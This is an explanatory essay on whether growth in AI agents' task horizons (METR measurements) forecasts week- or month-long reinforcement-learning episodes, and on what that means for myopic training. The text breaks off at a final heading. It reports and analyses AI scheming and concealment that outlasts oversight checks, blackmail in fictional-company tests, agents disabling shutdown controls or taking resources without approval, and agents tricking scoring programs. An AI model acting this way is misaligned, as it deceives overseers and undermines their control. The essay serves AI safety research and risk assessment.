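# AI task-horizon growth as a forecast of week-long and month-long training episodes

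## What task horizons, training episodes and myopic training are

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. They run commands, edit files, read the results and decide what to do next. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of the tasks agents can finish, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person, doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has been faster since then.

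Developers train agents by rewarding them for results. When the results arrive within minutes or hours, the training puts no direct pressure on a model to plan for next month, and some researchers regard that as a safeguard worth keeping. The safeguard weakens if useful work comes to require training in which the reward arrives only after weeks or months. Growth in task length matters to people who worry about the safety of advanced AI because it looks like a way to estimate when that will happen.

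### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called the reward, and the training program updates the model's parameters to make the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. An episode is one attempt, from the start of the task to the last reward that the program credits to that attempt. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes training an open-weight language model this way to repair Python software. Each episode began with a written description of a bug. Each action was one command, such as searching the files or replacing some lines of code, and the model received the command's output after each action. The episode ended when the model issued the command "submit". Tests then ran on the repaired code, and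 the model received its only reward, which was 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed.

The update worked by comparing attempts at the same bug. The researchers ran the model ten times on each bug, averaged the ten rewards, and scored each attempt as its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. If four of the ten attempts pass, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success scores roughly +1.2 and each failure roughly −0.8, ignoring a penalty for attempts with too many steps. Training makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more probable and everything it wrote in a failed one less probable. The program discards all ten attempts if they get the same reward, because there is nothing to compare. This training, together with a preliminary round on the model's own successful repairs, raised the share of problems that the model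 solved in a single try on a standard benchmark from 11% to 39%.

This scheme credits every action in an attempt based on the final result. If a test passes at the end, training reinforces the command that opened the right file fifty commands earlier, but it also reinforces any pointless commands in the same attempt. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), working out which actions deserve the credit is harder when interactions are longer and the only reward comes at the end.

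Anything that happens after an episode is scored also has no effect on the training update. For example, a repair that passes its tests earns the full reward even if it makes the software very hard to maintain for the next year.

### The task horizon

An AI agent's task horizon, which METR calls its time horizon, is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person with little prior context. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

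Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. It measures difficulty in hours, so it is easy to misread as the length of time an agent can work alone, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects outright. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go a piece of code that a person would build up by trial and correction.

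An agent's run time is the clock time it spends on a task. Run time can differ from human time, and both can differ from the reward delay, which is the clock time between an action and the reward that reflects its result. For example, an agent might take a minute to write an advertisement that would have taken a copywriter a day, while the sales figures that show whether it worked arrive three months later. A forecast about training episodes needs the reward delay, but the task horizon measures human time.

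### The incentivized episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period within which training directly pressures the model to account for the consequences of its actions. It extends as far into the future as an action's consequences can still affect the model's updates. Carlsmith points out that if a training run starts on January 1 and finishes on July 1, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update could have depended on anything later, and it may well be far shorter.

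People usually use "episode" more loosely, to mean a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, with the reward given at the end. Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive episode". It often coincides with the incentivized episode, because the environment resets between units and an action in one has no obvious way to affect the next. But calling a unit an episode doesn't guarantee that the two coincide.

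Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a small game. Each day an agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself or pass 10 points to the agent that plays the next day, and the designers define an episode as one day. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2020 and found that whether agents learned to pass on the points depended on the algorithm. With a plain policy-gradient method, the same family as in the bug-fixing example, the agents learned to take the point. With Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, some agents learned to pass on the points almost 90% of the time, although the designers had set the algorithm to ignore all reward from later days.

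Extra layers of selection can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains a thousand agents over a hundred games each and keeps whichever does best in the final game. This selection favours an agent that sacrifices early games to be stronger in the last, even if the updates within each game don't reward doing so. The pressure from selection may be much weaker than the pressure from the updates, though. So a developer's statement that a model trained on one-hour tasks is not enough to determine how far ahead the training rewarded it for looking. Finding out requires examining how training assigns credit, and Carlsmith thinks it will also require experiments. From here on, "episode" without an adjective means the incentivized episode.

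### Myopic training and myopic dispositions

Training is myopic when it never reinforces an action for consequences beyond a short, fixed period. *MONA* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the extreme case, in which the period is a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Myopic optimization maximizes r₀ alone. Applied to the bug-fixing agent, it would give the command that opens the right file no credit for the tests that pass at the end. An overseer would have to reward that command on the spot for looking promising, an arrangement known as step approval.

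*MONA* proposes myopic training, despite the information it discards, because ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model multi-step plans that earn high reward but that people would reject if they understood them. If no step earns credit for what later steps achieve, training can't reinforce the plan as a whole. The period can also be longer than one step. Training on hour-long tasks, with no credit for anything after the hour, is myopic in the sense that matters here, and a move to week-long episodes would end this more ordinary kind of myopic training.

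A myopic disposition is a trained model's tendency to give no weight to consequences beyond a short period. Myopic training aims to produce this disposition but can fail to. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. The second goal may produce equally good results in every ten-minute window and is arguably simpler, since it needs no cut-off. Evolution is a loose parallel, because it has run for only a few billion years and has never selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about the very distant future.

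Carlsmith calls this a beyond-episode goal, meaning one about what happens after the incentivized episode ends. If wanting coins next year leads the model to give up coins in the current ten-minute episode, its reward falls and the update works against whatever caused the sacrifice. Training does not correct a long-range goal that never reduces the model's reward. Myopic training is therefore stronger evidence that a model did not need to learn a long-range goal than that it did not learn one.

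Researchers who hope for a myopic disposition worry about a model that wants power, or wants to escape its overseers' control, and waits for its chance. Such a model would usually have to behave well through training and testing, spending effort and passing up opportunities, and would benefit only once people trusted it and had stopped looking closely. Carlsmith calls this scheming and lists three prerequisites: the model understands that it is in training, it has a beyond-episode goal, and it expects that earning reward now will bring more power to itself or to other AIs later. Without a beyond-episode goal, the model has no reason to wait. In 2023 he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than human in ability, aware of its situation, and trained by the standard methods of the day on varied, long real-world tasks. He said this was a gut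 estimate, and he named training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to lower the chance.

Even a reliably myopic model would still pose some dangers. A model that seeks only reward within the episode can still deceive its overseers, or try to escape their control, to get that reward. Carlsmith adds that this applies especially when the episode is quite long. A model with no goal beyond the episode could have reason to follow a plan that takes three weeks to produce reward if the episode lasts a month, but not if it lasts an hour.

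### The forecast as a chain

The forecast is that as task horizons grow, people will delegate longer work to agents. Developers will want the agents to do that work well, so they will train them with rewards that arrive at the end of longer episodes. Longer episodes reward planning over weeks or months, which will weaken the short-range dispositions that earlier training may have produced. Carlsmith expected commercial pressure in this direction and gave the example of aiming to make a lot of money for a company over the next year.

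Each link can fail, or hold several years later than a straight projection suggests. Longer horizons may not lead people to delegate tasks of the same length. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a professional's day of work.

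Delegating longer tasks to AI may not lengthen training episodes. An agent may finish a week of human work in hours, or a developer may find that a model trained on short tasks can also handle long ones. Carlsmith suspects that much of the research most useful for preventing an AI takeover, such as alignment and security research, may not need models that optimize over long periods. Long episodes may also be too awkward to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as a case where reinforcement learning is harder to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

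Longer episodes may also change a model's dispositions less than the forecast implies. Delaying reward by a month doesn't directly train a model to care about the next decade, and if myopic training never made the model myopic, longer episodes have no myopia to weaken. The following sections examine each step of the forecast in turn. They start with the last step, how long an episode must be before it rewards long-range planning, because that is the length projected task horizons have to reach.

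## How long an episode must be to reward long-range planning

### When an investment pays off within the episode

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent can earn 1 unit of reward a day for as long as its episode lasts. Alternatively, it can spend the first k days earning nothing while it gains tools or influence, and then earn g units a day for the rest of the episode. In an episode of T days, plain work earns T and investing earns g(T − k), so investing wins when

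T > kg/(g − 1).

If the investment takes five days and raises daily earnings by half (k = 5, g = 1.5), the threshold is 15 days. In a one-day episode, the investing agent earns nothing and the working agent earns 1 unit. In a week, the investing agent earns 3 units and the working agent earns 7. Over 30 days, the investing agent earns 37.5 units and the working agent earns 30. An update that compares attempts, like the one in the bug-fixing example, would then reinforce the investment.

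The formula has no timescale of its own. A ten-minute investment with the same payoff breaks even after half an hour, so hour-long episodes already reward some planning, such as writing a script before starting a repetitive job. Lengthening the episode raises the longest investment that can pay, which is T(g − 1)/g:

| Episode length | Investment raises earnings by 10% | by 50% | by 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
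| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 2 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 15 hours | 2.3 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 2.7 days | 10 days | 15 days |

The episode length that matters depends on which investments are worrying. Finding a password might take an agent minutes. Winning a group's trust or building a business takes weeks or more, and even a fast agent can't speed this up much because other people set the pace.

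A model may not learn to invest even when the episode is longer than the threshold. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that is present, if the behaviour would raise performance, and one that is revealed, if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. The formula covers only whether the incentive is present. To learn the behaviour, the model has to try it, and the gain has to stand out from chance variation between attempts. In a 16-day episode, investing earns 16.5 units instead of 16, and chance variation could easily hide that difference.

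Discounting can remove the incentive. If each day's reward counts for less than about 92% of the previous day's, the five-day investment isn't worthwhile however long the episode is, because 1.5 × γ⁵ is then below 1. A developer could therefore run month-long episodes and still not reward this plan. But the same discount would shrink a reward on day 30 to less than a tenth of its value, and delayed results are the reason for running long episodes.

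The least certain quantity is g. Philosophers discuss it as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither informal defences nor mathematical theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains some truth, but predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the illustration, such a chance would be a very large g, which lowers the threshold to little more than k. An agent that repairs software has no such opportunity. If extra computing power raises its earnings by 5%, a five-day effort to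 get it is worthwhile only in episodes longer than 105 days.

### Carlsmith's two cases

The illustration covers only what training rewards, not whether a model then comes to care about the more distant future. Carlsmith considers two ways this might happen.

In the first case, the developer trains the model on long but bounded episodes, such as a month. Training then takes into account how the model's actions on the first day turn out a month later, and it penalizes a model that ignores those consequences. Carlsmith notes that misaligned models with no goal beyond the episode would then look more like schemers, since they would have a reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the benefits came within the month.

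Training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month. Carlsmith gives the example of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, whose state can't affect any update made on Earth. As in the gold-coin example, training would work against a model that gave up reward to influence those galaxies, whether its episodes lasted five minutes or a year.

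Carlsmith thinks that long episodes make a beyond-episode goal at least somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that such a goal may be of little use to a model unless it is used to reasoning about distant consequences and good at predicting them. Month-long episodes would build these abilities anyway, leaving less for training to add before scheming becomes a workable strategy. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model which already cares about the next month will extend its concern to the indefinite future more readily than one which cares about the next five minutes. He doesn't know how to justify this intuition, and an appeal to simplicity doesn't obviously help, since "five minutes" isn't clearly a simpler cut-off than "a month".

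In the second case, the developer uses short episodes to produce a model that pursues distant results. A developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year doesn't have time to run many year-long episodes, but can reward the model now for actions that seem likely to increase next year's profit. The model might learn only to get high ratings from whoever assesses it. But if the method works as intended, the model learns to aim for profit a year from now, and the developer has deliberately given it a beyond-episode goal.

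How far ahead the model looks is then limited by how far ahead the assessor looks, not by the length of the episode. Carlsmith adds that an assessor's forecasts are probably a noisier guide than real results. An assessor might be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. A reward given after three years could depend on whether it did. Short-term assessment could therefore instil the wrong long-range goal without anyone noticing. But if the assessor judges well and is hard to manipulate, pursuing the intended goal earns close to the maximum reward, and the model would gain little by gaming the assessment.

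In the second case, training could produce long-range goals years before anyone runs a month-long episode, which is a problem for the forecast. Step approval carries some of the same risk, since an overseer who rewards a promising step is also guessing about later results.

### Three candidate thresholds

One candidate for the target length is the investment threshold, the episode length at which an agent gets more reward overall by first gaining resources. A developer could estimate it for a particular training task by asking what an agent could acquire, how long that would take and how much more reward it would then get, but the threshold differs from task to task.

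Another candidate is the episode length at which training can reinforce concealment that outlasts overseers' checks. An agent that hides misconduct during training needs to hide it only until the last reward arrives, so hour-long episodes can reinforce tricks that stay hidden for just an hour. If people reviewing an agent's work in ordinary use typically uncover misconduct within two weeks, they would catch most of these tricks. But month-long episodes can reinforce tricks that stay hidden for a month, long enough to get past the reviewers.

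Overseers can also check the agent during the episode. Suppose they have a 20% chance of catching the five-day investment just as it finishes, and that an agent they catch earns nothing more. The expected value of g falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the threshold doubles from 15 days to 30. If the chance of being caught is a third or more, the investment is never worthwhile. Good checks can therefore offset the effect of a longer episode. But if some attempts get through, the update reinforces the concealment that the checks failed to detect.

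Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) suggests a rough scale for this threshold. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026, and considers the danger that the model might secretly run a copy of itself on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic judged that the model probably couldn't act coherently and covertly for several months, and noted that a copy running for that long would also have to get past safeguards added later. Episodes of a month or more, with checks along the way, would give a model practice at staying coherent and covert over long periods.

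The last candidate is the point at which episodes have no fixed end. When the end is known, investing stops being worthwhile at some point before it, 15 days before in the illustration. If the episode could instead end on any day with the same small probability, the agent always has the same expected time ahead of it. The five-day investment is then worthwhile on every day of the episode, as long as the average length is at least 13 days. The length of the training run still limits an open-ended episode, unless the developer keeps updating the model while people use it.

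The investment threshold is the most useful of the three for forecasting. The concealment threshold depends on how good the overseers are, and a developer can choose to run open-ended episodes at any time, so growth in task length is weak evidence of when either will arrive. A week and a month are reasonable target lengths. If an investment raises earnings by half, a week-long episode rewards investments of about two days and a month-long episode rewards investments of ten. Ten days is long enough for plans that depend on other people. Neither length is a sharp cutoff, and if the payoffs are as small as Thorstad's scepticism would suggest, even a month is too short.

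### Whether length is the wrong variable

A sceptic could object that long-range goals may have little to do with episode length and might come instead from the text on which developers first train language models. The people who wrote that text make plans that last for years, so a model that learns to imitate them could pick up long-range goals before reinforcement learning begins. There is some evidence that text can have effects of this kind. In tests set in fictional companies, models from several developers have resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic believes that its own models learned this behaviour from the initial training on text and that later training failed to suppress it.

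Long-range goals could also come from the way training generalizes, as in the gold-coin example. Carlsmith says that wanting coins over all time could earn slightly more reward than a ten-minute goal if, being simpler, it leaves the model more capacity for collecting coins. Anthropic's April document lists a related possibility, in which training that rewards long-horizon planning could in theory generalize to power-seeking even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. Episode length matters in this case because of the habits that long tasks teach, even if no single investment passes the break-even point.

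The objection is strong for a model's goals but weaker for the skills it gains from training. A model can learn from books that people sometimes spend ten days gaining influence before they use it, but only an episode longer than ten days can directly reward the model for doing this well. Episode length is a poor guide to whether a model might have a long-range goal at all, but the length of the incentivized episode is close to the right variable for judging whether training will select for models that carry out long plans successfully.

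### Incentives that leak between episodes

The incentivized episode can be longer than the unit that developers call an episode. Language models, for example, learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Carlsmith explains that standard training also rewards the model for processing the current token in ways that help with later tokens, so it would be a mistake to call each prediction an episode and conclude that the model has no reason to prepare for later ones.

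In the classic experiments on such leaks, run by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, policy-gradient agents behaved myopically and some Q-learning agents did not. The agents were tiny by present standards. In the main test, each agent was a single adjustable number that set how often it defected. At each step the agent chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a full point at the next step, so always cooperating averaged 0 points a step and always defecting averaged −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent should have maximized only the present step's reward by defecting.

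Policy-gradient agents reliably defected until the researchers added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. Many of the agents then learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. The selection compared agents over several steps, so those now benefiting from their earlier cooperation tended to survive.

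The Q-learning agents also settled on cooperation in three of five runs, with the same discount factor of zero but no outer layer of selection, so selection over longer periods wasn't the only cause. This can happen because an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects just after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. Its running averages can then make cooperation look at least as good as defection, although defecting is always better for the present step.

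Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that when one agent cooperates, a different agent usually receives the benefit. This brought cooperation close to the level of the plain method, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents and very frequent replacement. The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further.

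These experiments show that setting a short horizon in the algorithm does not guarantee myopic training, but they don't measure how often modern training has the same problem. A developer that trains several versions of a language model and continues with the best one applies a similar outer layer of selection, but to far fewer candidates.

### Experiments on language models

The direct test would be to train copies of one model on similar tasks, some with short episodes and others with long ones, and compare how often they seek resources or hide what they are doing. A search found no published experiments of this kind from 2025 or 2026. Two recent studies measure the relevant behaviour but do not vary episode length.

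Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers also released intermediate versions from its training. The scenarios give a model openings to avoid shutdown, copy itself, hack computers or deceive people. Another language model judged whether each response contained reasoning towards such actions. The share that did was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning. It rose to 38.2% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two sample responses over the other. It peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the first and last of these stages.

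The reinforcement learning in this study rewarded answers that a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding. More of this training on short episodes did not steadily increase power-seeking responses, and eventually reduced them. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker for mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources, which fits the idea that short, narrow tasks are relatively safe. But the evidence is thin, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. The test also measures what a model writes about a scenario, and a model could stop expressing power-seeking reasoning but keep the underlying tendency.

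Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured actions instead. They gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was forbidden in most versions of the task. In one task, the agent had to preserve a training run that a cost-control system was about to stop. It could save the run's progress and ask for more time, or disable the shutdown controls. In another, a team was running out of money for cloud services, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, and the researchers ran each version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

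The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, more than any other change tested. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

These results don't settle whether longer training episodes would make the behaviour more common, because the tasks were short and the ten models differ in many ways besides the length of their training episodes. The large differences between models suggest that a developer's other choices can matter a great deal, so comparing one developer's long-episode model with another's short-episode model would be weak evidence about the effect of episode length.

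### Short episodes as an argument in risk reports

Anthropic has used a version of the episode-length argument in its published risk assessments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave several reasons to think that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable released model, had no dangerous and consistently pursued goals. One was that the model's training did not include the "ultra-long-horizon or real-world-facing tasks" that could plausibly reward power-seeking. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model, Anthropic wrote nearly the same sentence, but said that it avoids such tasks. Neither document specifies how long a task must be to count as ultra-long.

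To support the claim, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate its training environments from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No environment scored above 18, though the rating failed to run for a small minority. The rating instructions cover open-ended objectives and whether extra resources or influence would help a model earn reward, but not episode length. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the tasks were narrow than that they were short.

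Anthropic repeated the exercise in April for Claude Mythos Preview, using an early version of that model as the rater. Again, no environment scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the 0.3% that the rater had failed to assess, and found nothing concerning. Anthropic concluded that the background risk of power-seeking was relatively low because it did not train on environments likely to encourage it. But in August, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

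An older, similar-sounding argument relies on limits to a model's ability. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists the claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Longer task horizons directly undermine this argument. By April 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. The argument from training incentives can still hold as task horizons grow, as long as the developer keeps its training tasks short and narrow.

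## How a task horizon is measured and what the figures say

Until November 2026, METR's horizon figures came from tasks that would take a person at most 30 hours, which is less than a 40-hour working week. Any claim that an agent has a one-week horizon therefore depends either on newer, longer tasks or on extrapolation from shorter ones.

### Timing people and testing agents

METR's main task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST and five machine-learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Each task has to be self-contained, checkable by a program and a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone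 who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR measures how long a task takes humans by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and asking them to finish as quickly as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A single slow attempt distorts the geometric mean less than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. About four people attempt a typical task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For the 29% of tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

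The agent then attempts each task about six to eight times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or fail. METR searches for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and human reviewers correct those scores.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR fits a separate curve for each agent. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation it is

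log-odds of success = α − β log₂(human time).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so log-odds of zero mean an even chance. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how far its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Fitting finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks come in families of similar problems, so each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

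Suppose an agent has α = 2.4 and β = 0.6, with human time in hours. Its log-odds are zero when log₂(human time) is 4, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so the agent reaches 80% on tasks 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings shorter. Its 80% horizon is 16/2^2.3, or about 3.2 hours. A 99% horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

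A β of 0.6 is realistic for some models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.57. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is flatter. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.4. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would therefore treat Claude Opus 4.6 as a model for tasks of about one hour.

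### The series of readings

The table gives METR's 50% horizons with their 95% confidence intervals. The original task set, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks, including 14 of eight hours or more. METR raised the number of these longer tasks to 31 in version 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
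|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
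| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) |

The first five rows predate March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

To produce an interval, METR's program draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task. It fits a new curve to each sample, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval mostly shows how much a horizon might have changed if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. Models in the same column face the same tasks, so a comparison between two of them is more reliable than their overlapping intervals suggest.

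A model's measured horizon depends partly on the tasks used. When METR moved to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR replaced its testing software at the same time. When it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks in both systems, it got 122 minutes in one and 164 in the other, but it attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

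METR's series also lacked horizons for several recent models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks that are shorter and longer than it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those 31. If an agent passes most of the long tasks, there is little data to locate the point where its success rate falls to 50%. The upper limit for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set.

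Because there are so few long tasks, the results on very short ones have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve. The curve predicts that an agent with a 12-hour horizon will almost never fail a one-minute task, but real agents occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the estimated 50% horizon. Alexander Barry tested this in a March 2026 note for METR by changing the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The same change made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of other models, which were further from the upper end of the range of task lengths.

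Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The figure for Mythos Preview deserves at least as much caution. It is good evidence that the model could do many tasks that take a person a full day, but it can't reliably distinguish a horizon of 16 hours from one of 40.

### How far reasonable choices move a reading

Barry tried other changes, most of which also lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where the pass rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon.

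Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Barry fitted about a dozen alternatives, and reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. One of the simplest, which gives every model the same slope (β), best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. This is a reason to doubt that Opus 4.6's unusually flat curve reflects a real difference between it and other models.

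Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested cutting the leading models' horizons by roughly 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Applying the same correction to the private tasks alone gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure and at the bottom of its interval.

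Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who give up on a task would often have needed longer than those who finish it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also reports that accounting for uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. But if those times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

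Errors that affect all tasks alike distort the estimated growth rate less than the task horizon itself, and in ErnestScribbler's variations the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length could distort the growth rate more. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

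Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, they replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that all the systems share. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did on all 12 measures.

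The correction hardly matters for recent models, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the most capable ones. The estimates that changed most belong to systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these moved outside METR's original intervals. The finding matters more beyond 30 hours, where, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, there is no reason to assume that the straight line continues. If difficulty barely rises between week-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability could carry the horizon from a week to a month. If it rises unusually steeply there, progress could appear to stall just short of a month.

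### The longer tasks of November 2026

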